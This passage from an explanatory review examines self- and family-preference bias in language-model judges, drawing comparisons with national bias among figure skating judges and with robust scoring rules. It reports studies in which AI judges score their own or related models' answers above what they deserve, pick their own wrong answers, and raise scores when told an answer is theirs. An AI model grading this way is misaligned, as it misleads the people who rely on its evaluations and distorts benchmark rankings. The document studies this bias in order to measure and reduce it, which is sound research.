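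This doesn't mean that familiarity causes 61 percent of family preference. Coefficients in this kind of regression can change size when a researcher adds a variable, even if that variable explains none of the original effect. Similar training could also lead two models both to find each other's text predictable and to agree about what a good answer contains, in which case predictability would go along with the preference without producing it. And a judge may find some answers predictable because they are good. Settling this would take an experiment that changes how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

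### How much the choice of judges matters

The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Awuni and colleagues ran 72 versions of the analysis, varying the requests, judge sizes and treatment of ties. The average preference was positive in every version but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduced the main figure from 6.7 to 3.7 points. A rerun with the small models as judges gave 6.6 points, but those models had presumably written the answers, so this would partly be a test of self-preference.

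Order effects may be lowering the main figure, because conflicting verdicts hide any family preference and more than half of all pairs produced them. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the preference was 21.1 points. This figure isn't a corrected estimate, because a disproportionate share of those pairs came from the Qwen judge, which changed its verdict least often.

The researchers also compared different panels with a balanced one containing all four families. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates changed 18.5 percent of pairwise outcomes. These changes cannot all be attributed to family preference, because judges also differ in accuracy, taste and sensitivity to order. A panel consisting only of Gemma changed 58.3 percent of outcomes, largely because Gemma tends to pick whichever answer comes first.

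A modest preference can matter when models' scores are close. Among the top ten models on one version of the AlpacaEval leaderboard, the median gap between neighbours was 1.09 points. If one of four judges favoured a related candidate by 6.7 points, the candidate's average would rise by about 1.7 points. The comparison is rough because support and leaderboard win rates are different quantities.

### Family preference against human scores and answer keys

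Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had far more human labels. They had nine models answer 596 prompts and then grade all 5,364 answers. Three trained raters also scored each answer on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness. Leaving out a term for the quality being scored, their regression was

$$\tilde{S}_{mj} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S_m + \gamma_j\,\text{own}_{mj} + \lambda_{F(j)}\,\text{family}_{mj} + \varepsilon_{mj}$$

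The score that judge $j$ gives an answer by model $m$ is $\tilde{S}_{mj}$, and $S_m$ is the human score. The terms $\alpha$ and $\delta_j$ cover general leniency, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human scores. The variable $\text{own}$ is 1 if the judge wrote the answer, and $\text{family}$ is 1 if a different model from its family did. These two variables separate self-preference ($\gamma_j$) from family preference ($\lambda_{F(j)}$).

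GPT and Claude judges gave related models higher scores than the human ratings warranted, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored both Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet too high. The effects were small, but the candidates' scores were also close together. Most averages fell between 0.90 and 1.0, and a difference of 0.02 could change whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked higher.

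A weakness of this method is that human scores measure quality imperfectly. The raters' agreement beyond chance was only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same score 81 percent of the time. If the raters miss some of what makes one model's answers better, a judge's deserved praise can appear as favouritism in the regression. As a check, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with the average score from judges in other model families and got similar results. This version of the method is close to comparing different judges' scores for the same answer.

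Pombal and colleagues had more reliable gold labels for the two benchmarks that a program could check. They also calculated a family version of their self-preference ratio, which replaces the judge's own failures with those of related models. A ratio of 1 again means no preference.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.16* | 11.91 | 1.37 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.50* | 8.95 | 1.10 |
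| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.10* | 1.62 | 0.89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.72 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.03* | 1.04 | 1.10 |

*The 95 percent interval includes 1.

The two GPT models stand out on code. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38 percent of the tests that its own code failed, about 22 percent of those that GPT-oss-120B's code failed, and an average of 1.9 percent for unrelated models. GPT-oss-120B was more lenient to GPT-5's code (about 30 percent) than to its own (20 percent). The hard-to-spot mistakes and shared misreadings that may inflate GPT-5's self-preference ratio are a more likely explanation for this than favour towards a related model.

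Pombal and colleagues point out that the Gemma judges overrated other Gemma models on HealthBench, particularly the smallest. Little of this is specific to the family, because Qwen and Llama judges overrated the smallest Gemma model by similar amounts. After adjustment for general leniency, the two larger Gemma judges overrated it by 3.1 and 4.4 points out of 100, compared with 4.9 for the middle-sized Qwen judge, 4.1 for the smallest Qwen judge and more than 3 for both Llama judges. Self-preference also does not always extend to related models. GPT-5 overrated itself on this benchmark but underrated GPT-oss-120B by 1.5 points.

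### Newer judge models

All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and many are open-weight models that were never among the strongest. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* is more current. Its eight judges, two from each of four model families, include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Each judge ranked all eight models' answers to 620 clinical questions.

A judge placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The two judges from a family placed that family's two answers 1.27 places higher than the six outside judges did. The study warns that the family figure doesn't isolate family preference, because half of the placements in it are of a judge's own answer. The two averages can still be separated roughly. Let $s$ be a judge's advantage to its own answer and $r$ its advantage to its relative's answer, both compared with the six outsiders. Then

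$$\frac{s + r}{2} = 1.27 \qquad \text{and} \qquad s - \frac{r}{7} = 1.22$$

The second equation subtracts $r/7$ because one of the seven other judges is the relative. Solving the equations gives about 1.4 places for a judge's own answer and 1.2 for its relative's. If the family average gives equal weight to both judges, these models favour a relative's answer almost as much as their own. The physicians' review was still incomplete, so it is unclear whether the answers deserved this favour.

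*M-GATE*, the translation benchmark, shows a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. On its harder items, relative to work from other developers, judges scored work from their own developer 0.034 higher than the other judges did, and work from their own model 0.035 higher. Most of the developer effect came from the Google judge.

Other recent studies differ on which models are biased. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), a study of complaint handling, all four judges favoured their own family most. The bias was strongest in Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 and much weaker in GPT-5, nearly the reverse of what Spiliopoulou and colleagues and Pombal and colleagues found for Llama and GPT. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared how often different judges picked the same family. The Gemma and Llama judges picked their smaller relatives 3.8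 and 2.6 percentage points more often than the other judges did, but the Qwen judge picked its relative 2.8 points less often.

Some of these checks are too small or too simple to be conclusive. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a nutrition benchmark, used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a control because no Claude model was a candidate. It found that GPT-4o-mini gave OpenAI models an extra 0.125 rubric points, but with only four such models, this could easily be chance. In *GAUGE* (2026), which evaluates models that carry out tasks for simulated users, a Claude Opus 4.8 judge scored Claude models higher than a GPT-5.5 judge did. On a seven-point scale, the gap between the judges' scores was 0.75 points larger for Claude models than for other models. With only two judges, this could mean either that Opus favoured Claude models or that GPT-5.5 marked them down. The judges still ranked the candidates in nearly the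 same order. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) instead compared judges with people who had voted on the same kinds of contests between models. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet favoured Anthropic's models more than the voters did, and Google's Flash-Lite favoured Google's. But Claude Haiku marked Anthropic's models down, and another judge, Luna, showed no preference for its own developer's models and strongly favoured Anthropic's. Sharing a developer is therefore probably a poor explanation for which models a judge favours.

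### Similar models from different companies

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore ignored the name and measured how alike two models are in their answers to multiple-choice questions. Counting agreements would not be enough, because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time must agree on at least about 81 percent of questions even if they have nothing in common. Their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

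$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + \frac{(1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)}{n-1}$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models pick the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. The average probability a model assigns to the correct option is $\bar{p}$, and the number of options is $n$. The last term is the chance that two independent models make the same wrong choice.

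Suppose two models are each right on 60 percent of ten-option questions and give the same answer on 60 percent. Independent models with the same accuracy would agree on 0.36 + 0.16/9, or about 38 percent. The similarity is (0.60 − 0.38)/(1 − 0.38), or about 0.36. A value of 0 means the models agree only as often as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. Unlike a simple correlation of errors, the measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

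Goel and colleagues tested nine judges and 39 candidates on 8,707 difficult questions. The candidates answered each question twice, once by choosing an option and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each candidate's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67 percent from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple choice, however, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41 percent of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51 percent.

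The pattern extended well beyond model families. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation is legitimate, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. The researchers therefore removed the part of both the scores and the similarity figures that the candidate's accuracy could predict, then correlated what remained. The correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but stayed statistically significant for all nine judges. They were generally weaker for the larger judges.

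A judge may give related models higher scores without favouritism, or even a preference for their style, because it will probably accept mistakes that it would have made itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, isolated this effect by using one model's multiple-choice answers as the answer key for the others. This grading took no account of who wrote an answer or how it was worded, but it still inflated the scores of models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company. The equivalent in sport would be a judge who overlooks a technical fault because coaches in the judge's own country teach it as correct.

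Goel and colleagues also can't show that similarity causes the higher scores. That would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do that.

### Why a model's country is hard to name

Sports regressions use a yes-or-no variable to mark whether a judge and an athlete are compatriots. Such a variable is much less reliable for marking whether two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87 percent of the questions they both got wrong, though they know of no public link between the two models. By the same measure, two Llama models with a known common ancestor matched on 97 percent, and the average for 71 models was about 60 percent.

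On that set of models, coming from the same company raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2.2 percentage points, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy mattered more, with agreement rising by about 5.5 points when one of the two models was one standard deviation more accurate. Goel and colleagues likewise found, among 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes even when they came from different developers.

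This also holds for recent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models on 400 pairs of answers with known winners. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.42 for judges from different companies and 0.40 for two Gemini models. The average correlation between these judges' errors and those of a group of small open-weight models was only 0.07. At least for mistakes on this test, strong models may be most similar to other strong models, whichever company made them.

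Scholten and colleagues found that ski jumping judges also favour athletes from culturally similar countries. Nationality still works well as a label in sport, but similarity between models can distort the basic measurement of family preference. For example, a judge might overrate its own family by 4 points, similar models from other companies by 3 and all other models by 0. If half of the outside models are similar, the judge overrates outside models by 1.5 points on average. A study of family preference would then report 2.5 points instead of 4, and would miss the 3 points for similar outsiders.

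Replacing the label with a measure of similarity would help, but CAPA, one such measure, works on questions with a fixed set of options. Judge models mostly grade free text, for which researchers have no comparable measure.

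## Experiments that hide or disguise who wrote an answer

It is nearly impossible to hide a skater's identity from the judges, but easy to hide which model wrote an answer. Removing the model's name is not enough to prevent self-preference, though. Most of the experiments that found self-preference used answers without names, so something in the answer itself must affect the judge.

Self-preference has two main explanations. The judge may recognise its own writing and favour it for that reason, or it may favour any text it finds predictable, and its own text is usually the most predictable.

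### Whether judges recognise their own writing

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested the first explanation on news summaries. They showed GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of unlabelled summaries, one of each pair written by the model itself, and asked in separate prompts which one it had written and which one it preferred. On articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, GPT-4 picked its own summary with an average probability of 0.75 when asked which it had written and 0.91 when asked which it preferred, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The two weaker models were fairly close to 0.5 on both questions.

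The team then trained the weaker models a little further, on summaries of 500 articles, to pick out their own work. As a control, it trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels. GPT-3.5 then had these scores on CNN and Daily Mail articles:

| Extra training | Recognition | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Pick its own summary (BBC articles) | 0.74 | 0.75 |
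| Pick its own summary (CNN and Daily Mail) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Pick the longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Pick the summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Pick the more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Preference rose almost exactly as much as recognition, even when the training articles came from a different news outlet. Panickssery and colleagues took this as initial evidence that recognition causes preference, and saw further support in the control results, which followed the same linear relationship.

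The controls suggest a simpler explanation, though. Learning to pick the longer summary shouldn't change which summary a model identifies as its own, yet it changed the answers to the recognition and preference questions by a similar amount. The prompts were nearly identical and all required the reply "1" or "2", so the training may have taught GPT-3.5 to answer every question about two summaries in the same way. In that case, its preference for its own summaries rose because it was still answering the recognition question when asked for its preference.

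The original self-preference is doubtful too, since it disappeared when *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* added the answer-swap control.

A correlation between recognition and preference could also arise because models identify the answers they prefer as their own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models were asked to identify their own answers and picked the ones they considered best.

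Newer models do badly when asked directly who wrote a text. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) had ten models each write 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, then try to name the author of every text from a list of the ten. They were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. At least 94 percent of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although models from those families had written only 40 percent of the texts. In one reasoning trace, GPT-5 ruled out GPT-5 as a possible author, reasoning that it had not been released yet.

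A judge can react to a familiar style without being able to name the author, and picking its own text from a pair is probably easier than identifying a single text. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes work by Ackerman and colleagues in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct recognised its own writing. They also found a pattern in the model's internal activity that they could adjust to make it claim or deny having written a text. Researchers could test the recognition explanation more directly than they can with training by adjusting this pattern while the model judges answers and checking whether its preferences change.

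### Whether judges favour predictable text

A language model assigns a probability to each token, given the text before it. Perplexity combines these probabilities into one measure of how surprising a text is to the model:

$$\text{PPL} = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens at each step. Replacing the last token with a synonym that has a probability of 1/64 raises the perplexity to 8, although the meaning is the same. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it wrote them by choosing likely tokens.

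In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) tested whether this explains self-preference. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of models' answers. GPT-4 as judge agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other answer. This difference of 52 percentage points was the largest bias among the eight judges.

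Some of that gap could arise without bias. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 comparisons, and the 278 it lost were probably closer on average. Even an unbiased judge would disagree with the voters more often in close comparisons.

The team then grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity. Most judges favoured the more predictable answer, and several did so more strongly than people did. For a given difference in perplexity, most judges were about as likely to choose another model's answer as their own. This suggests that judges respond to how predictable an answer is rather than to who wrote it.

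However, Wataoka and colleagues could not test this explanation on GPT-4, the most biased judge, because they could not obtain its perplexities. Several of the judges they did test had little or no self-preference to explain. Awuni and colleagues later found that predictability accounts for much of family preference, which fits the explanation but is also only an association.

### Telling the two explanations apart

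The best test would vary recognition and predictability separately. If predictability causes the bias, a judge should favour another model's answer when it is highly predictable and stop favouring its own when the wording is unusual. If recognition causes the bias, the judge should favour any answer it believes is its own, even an unusually worded one, and predictability alone should not help another model's answer. A false label provides another test, because it changes the stated author but not the text.

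Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, first removed differences in wording by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose story elements from a list of 200 prewritten sentences. Each model chose a set of 20 elements, and repeated this 30 times. The choices were still distinctive, and a simple program could identify which model had chosen a set 51 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent by chance. The same ten models then scored all 300 sets from 1 to 7 without being told which model had chosen each one.

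Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to zero when they left out two judges that gave almost every set the same scores. They also found no significant average self-preference when they kept all ten judges but let the effect differ between them, although it varied a good deal from judge to judge.

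Chae and colleagues see this as evidence against familiarity, since each model should be most familiar with its own choices. But they did not measure perplexity, and a shuffled list of sentences that someone else wrote is a poor test of familiarity. As they note, such a list also gives a judge little to recognise. The result therefore favours neither explanation, but it suggests that self-preference on unlabelled answers depends largely on wording, at least in a task with no right answer.

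### True and false author labels

In their second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired sets that a judge had scored almost equally, one it had chosen and one chosen by another model. The judge then scored each set under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model". The first label raised scores by 0.43 points relative to the second. Which model had actually chosen the set made almost no difference (0.02 points).

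These are the changes from each judge's scores without labels:

| Judge | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10* |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02* | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02* |
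| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

*Not significantly different from zero.

Every judge gave higher scores under the "own" label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for sets labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for sets labeled as another model's.

When the researchers repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale and novelty scores by 0.24, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The effect was smaller on this more realistic task.

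This is good evidence that judges respond to being told who wrote something, but it does not show that they work out the author when nobody tells them. Evaluators can also easily avoid telling a judge who wrote an answer, except in systems where a model reviews and revises its own drafts.

Labels with product names are harder to interpret because the names also carry reputations. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to choose the best of three blog posts, one by each model. Correct labels raised Claude's votes for its own posts from 46.7 to 60 percent, but cut Gemini's from 45.3 to 11.3 percent. When the researchers labelled Claude's posts as Gemini's, Claude's votes for them fell to 18.5 percent. The study used only ten blog topics, so the exact figures are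 not very reliable, but if Gemini simply favoured posts carrying its own name, correct labels would not have cut its votes for them so sharply.

Older results with names are just as uneven. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the names on the two summaries, GPT-4's preference for its own fell from 0.73 to 0.32 on BBC articles but only from 0.94 to 0.89 on CNN and Daily Mail articles. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a study by Koo and colleagues in which real names reduced self-preference in large models and increased it in small ones.

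In a cybersecurity experiment, labelling a rival's plan with the judge's own name made almost no difference to ratings when averaged across four AI judges. *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) describes how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok chose security measures for a network on a fixed budget, then rated one another's plans on a six-step scale. One test compared each judge's rating of a rival's plan under the judge's own name with its rating of the same plan when unnamed, in 27 combinations of network and budget. The average change was +0.33 for ChatGPT, +0.11 for Claude, −0.26 for Gemini and −0.19 for Grok.

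This test could easily have missed a modest effect because it had 27 pairs of ratings per judge, while Chae and colleagues collected 480 ratings for each. The relabelled test also appears to have included only the four models' plans. In the anonymous test, judges were told to grade eight plans comparatively, including a deliberately poor one. Without the weak plans, judges might rate the other four lower, which could hide a small benefit from the name.

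Calling the deliberately poor plan "optimal" raised its average rating by 1.68 points, so the judges were not simply ignoring labels. A product name gives much less information about a plan's quality, and a judge can only favour its own name if it knows which product it is.

### Changing a few words

Once labels are removed, the only remaining clues to who wrote an answer are in its text. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to make these clues harder to recognise. Their judges answered multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words, choosing an option and giving a short reason. Each judge then compared its answer with another model's, and the researchers measured harmful self-preference.

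Another model then replaced two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, leaving the rival's answer unchanged. Harmful self-preference fell in the five main judges and in four others, for which the researchers give exact figures:

| Judge | Chose its own wrong answer | After two synonyms | Recognised its own answers | After two synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 73.2% | 66.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
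| Kimi K2 | 71.2% | 67.8% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 71.7% | 68.6% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 39.4% | 36.1% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

A drop of 3 to 7 percentage points is a lot for two words, but most of the harmful self-preference remained.

Mahbub and Feng attribute the drop to weaker recognition. When the judge's own answer was the wrong one, recognition and preference correlated at 0.63, so judges tended to choose the wrong answers they identified as their own. The table doesn't fit this explanation very well, because Mistral Small's preference fell the most even though it almost never identified its own answers and the synonyms hardly changed that.

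Predictability explains the result at least as well. A model's own words are usually the ones it gives the highest probability, so replacing them tends to raise the perplexity of its answer, as in the three-token example. Such changes should matter less in another model's text, which was less predictable to begin with. Both explanations predict Mahbub and Feng's finding that judges reacted much more to synonyms in their own answers than in other models' answers.

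### Making both answers sound alike

Mahbub and Feng had a judge paraphrase its rival's answer without changing the meaning, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-recognition and harmful self-preference both increased, whereas the preference should have disappeared if wording were its only cause.

Their explanation is that once the styles match, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with, even if that is its own wrong answer. The option an answer defends is then the clue to who wrote it, and rewording can't hide that option.

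Much of this apparent self-preference does not depend on the judge having written the answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applied the answer swap to three judges on the same questions. Llama 4 Scout voted for its own wrong answers 35.3 percent of the time, but only 6.5 percentage points of that depended on having written them. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B favoured other models' wrong answers over their own. The test left out DeepSeek-V3, which had shown an especially strong tendency to stick to its own wrong answers.

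On other tasks, some of the larger judges still favoured their own answers when the substitute had reached the same wrong conclusion, so shared belief isn't the whole explanation either.

Mahbub and Feng also tested whether judges respond more to their own style or their own beliefs. They paired the judge's chosen option with a reason written for it by the rival, and the rival's correct option with a reason written by the judge. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option when they had written the reason for it, while the weaker judges became less likely. The researchers conclude that stronger models respond more to their own style. But stronger models may just write more convincing reasons, which would explain both results.

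### What rewriting does to the quality

Rewriting an answer can reveal a bias only if the answer's quality stays the same. Thirty people compared 500 answers before and after the synonym replacement, and on average saw no difference in quality.

But weakening a judge's preference for its own answers can also make it reject good ones. Across all comparisons with exactly one correct answer, six of the nine judges became more accurate after the change. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, while DeepSeek-V3's fell by 2.8. Mahbub and Feng changed only the judge's own answer, so it is unclear what would happen if an evaluator changed both answers in the same way, as a fair procedure would have to.

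Code allows a stricter check on restyling, because researchers can run both versions and compare the outputs. Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle the judges' code and discarded the 2 percent of cases in which the output changed. When Llama-3.3-70B compared its own code with GPT-3.5's, its rate of harmful self-preference fell from 77 to 45 percent after the restyling, although it recognised its own code about as often as before. The percentages suggest a sample of only about 22 cases, but the result is another sign that self-preference can fall without a matching fall in recognition.

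Full paraphrasing is riskier than replacing words with synonyms, because a judge may weaken an argument when it rewrites an answer it disagrees with. This could partly explain why self-preference rose when judges paraphrased their rivals' answers. The human raters checked only the synonym replacements, so their ratings don't rule this out.

A third model could rewrite both answers instead. Chae and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 even out the style of their research proposals before any judge scored them. This removes much of each author's wording, but it may also make a confusing answer clearer, which is a problem if the judge is grading clarity. Even a perfect rewrite has to preserve the substance. A rewritten medical answer, for example, must still recommend the same treatment, and a judge will probably favour the treatment it would have recommended itself.

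## What panels and trimmed means can and cannot remove

Suppose that one judge on a panel of nine favours a compatriot and the other eight are honest. An appendix to Liu and Shen's skating study works out how much of the favouritism reaches the final score. Judge $j$ gives the performance a mark of

$$y_j = \lambda + aC_j + u_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is the true quality of the performance, and $a$ is the premium that only the compatriot adds ($C_j$ is 1 for the compatriot and 0 for the other judges). The honest errors $u_j$ are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. In a plain average of the nine marks, the premium raises the score by $a/9$. The trimmed mean uses only seven of the marks.

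### Why small biases survive trimming

If the premium is very small, the compatriot's mark is about as likely as any other to be the highest or lowest, so it is kept after trimming with a probability of 7/9. If it is kept, it is one of seven marks and has a weight of 1/7. The premium therefore raises the expected score by 7/9 × 1/7 = 1/9 of its size, the same as in a plain average of all nine marks.

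Trimming can increase a judge's influence on an individual score. At the 2026 Olympics, Mikhail Shaidorov's quadruple flip received five grades of 3 and four of 2. Dropping one of each leaves an average of 18/7, or 2.57. If one of the judges who gave a 2 had given a 3, the trimmed mean would have been 19/7, or 2.71, a rise of 0.14. A plain average of all nine grades would have risen by 0.11.

As the premium grows, the compatriot's mark is more often the highest, and the rule drops it more often. If $\lambda$ is 0 and $\sigma$ is 1, the expected trimmed mean is

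$$\bar{T}(a) = \frac{a - H(a) - L(a)}{7}$$

where $H(a)$ and $L(a)$ are the expected values of the panel's highest and lowest marks. All nine marks add up to $a$ on average, and the formula subtracts the two that the rule drops. Dividing the result by $a/9$ gives the pass-through, the share of the bias that reaches the score relative to a plain average. With all amounts in units of $\sigma$, the formula gives:

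| Premium | Effect on plain average | Effect on trimmed mean | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.055 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.103 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.170 | 76% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.196 | 59% |
| Extremely large | No limit | 0.203 | Close to 0 |

Some bias remains in the last row, even though the rule always drops an extremely inflated mark, because the rule drops the compatriot's mark instead of the highest honest one and still drops the lowest honest one. The lowest of eight honest marks is on average 1.42 standard deviations below the true quality, so the average of the remaining seven is too high by 1.42/7, or about 0.20 standard deviations.

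This cap is useful against an outrageous mark, but most biased judges stay far below it. Liu and Shen calculate that about 97 percent of the median judge's premium passes through, which by the formula above corresponds to a premium of about 0.6 standard deviations. The share is 87.5 percent for a judge at the 95th percentile, and between 86 and 96 percent for the French judge's marks in the disputed Olympic ice dance event. Even among seven judges whom the International Skating Union investigated for national bias, trimming would have removed a substantial share of the premium only in the most extreme cases.

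The model trims each judge's total, while skating trims the scores for every element and component separately. Liu and Shen scored the 2026 Olympics both ways to check whether this difference matters. Both methods produced the same winner in all 16 segments and the same medallists in the four individual events. In their simulations of the ice dance event, having the French judge on the panel raised the French couple's margin in the rhythm dance by about 0.8 points after trimming, more than the 0.46 points by which the couple won that segment.

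### What a median adds and what it costs

The figure of 1/9 also applies to any other rule that treats the nine judges alike and raises the score by one point when every judge adds a point. Such a rule divides that point among the judges, so if their honest errors are similar, each judge's average share is 1/9. Under the median, for example, a small premium affects the score only when the compatriot's mark is the middle one. This happens one time in nine, and the premium then counts in full. So no rule of this kind can filter out a bias that is small compared with honest disagreement.

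The rules differ in how they handle large biases. A judge whose mark is already above the median can't change the median by raising that mark further. A judge whose mark is below the median can raise the median by giving a mark above it, but only as far as the next mark up. Moulin's theorem about honest voting under the median rests on the same fact. If a judge wants the score close to a preferred value, giving any other mark can only leave the median where it is or move it further from that value. As long as five of the nine marks are honest, the median lies between the lowest and highest honest marks.

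Statisticians measure this kind of resistance with the breakdown point, the smallest share of marks that, if corrupted, can push the result arbitrarily far. It is one in nine for the plain average, two in nine for the trimmed mean, and five in nine for the median. The trimmed mean breaks down at two because trimming drops only one of two inflated marks.

A scoring rule that limits the effect of extreme marks can still give a wrong score. One wildly inflated mark raises the expected median of nine by 0.15 standard deviations, only slightly less than the 0.20 for the trimmed mean. Two such marks raise the median by 0.35, three by 0.64 and four by 1.16. In skating, two judges from the same federation can't sit on one panel, but a panel of models might easily include two that are related to the same candidate.

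The median loses precision because it ignores how far the other marks are from the middle. If all nine judges are honest and their errors are normal, the median is about as noisy as a plain average of six judges. The trimmed mean loses much less precision and is about as good as a plain average of eight and a half judges. The extra noise matters a great deal in a skating final, which happens once, but less on a benchmark with thousands of answers, where random errors mostly cancel. Grading more answers doesn't reduce a steady bias, though.

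Many panels of models have only three judges, so dropping the highest and lowest marks leaves only the median. The cap on a single judge's influence then rises from 0.20 to 0.56 standard deviations, and there is no cap if two of the three judges are biased.

If judges return verdicts instead of marks, the equivalent of the median is a majority vote, but small biases affect it differently. One judge's vote decides the outcome only when the other eight split four to four. If those eight vote independently and are equally likely to pick either answer, this happens 27 percent of the time. A judge that is 10 percentage points more likely to vote for a relative then raises the relative's chance of winning by 2.7 points, but its average share of the votes by only 1.1. If each of the other judges instead has an 80 percent chance of picking the better answer, an even split happens less than 5 percent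 of the time, and the same bias adds about half a point to the relative's chance of winning. Compared with averaging the votes, majority voting therefore reduces the effect of favouritism when one answer is clearly better and increases it in close cases, where fair judging matters most to a benchmark's results.

### When one model judge fails completely

Model judges also make errors that a skating judge never would. A model may refuse to grade an answer or reply in the wrong format, and the program that reads its reply may then record a zero. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, studied what such failures do to a panel's score. If judge $i$ fails with probability $\alpha_i$ and gives an average score of $\mu_i$ when it does, the expected average of $N$ judges is

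$$y^* + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i(\mu_i - y^*)$$

where $y^*$ is the correct score. Suppose that an answer deserves a 3, and that one of three judges returns a zero 30 percent of the time. The expected average is then too low by 1/3 × 0.3 × 3, or 0.3 points. If failed scores can be any number at all, the error has no limit, however many judges there are.

Their replacement for the average is the geometric median. It applies when each judge scores an answer on several qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, so that the judge's scores form a point in space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' points:

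$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_z \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert z - \hat{y}_i \rVert$$

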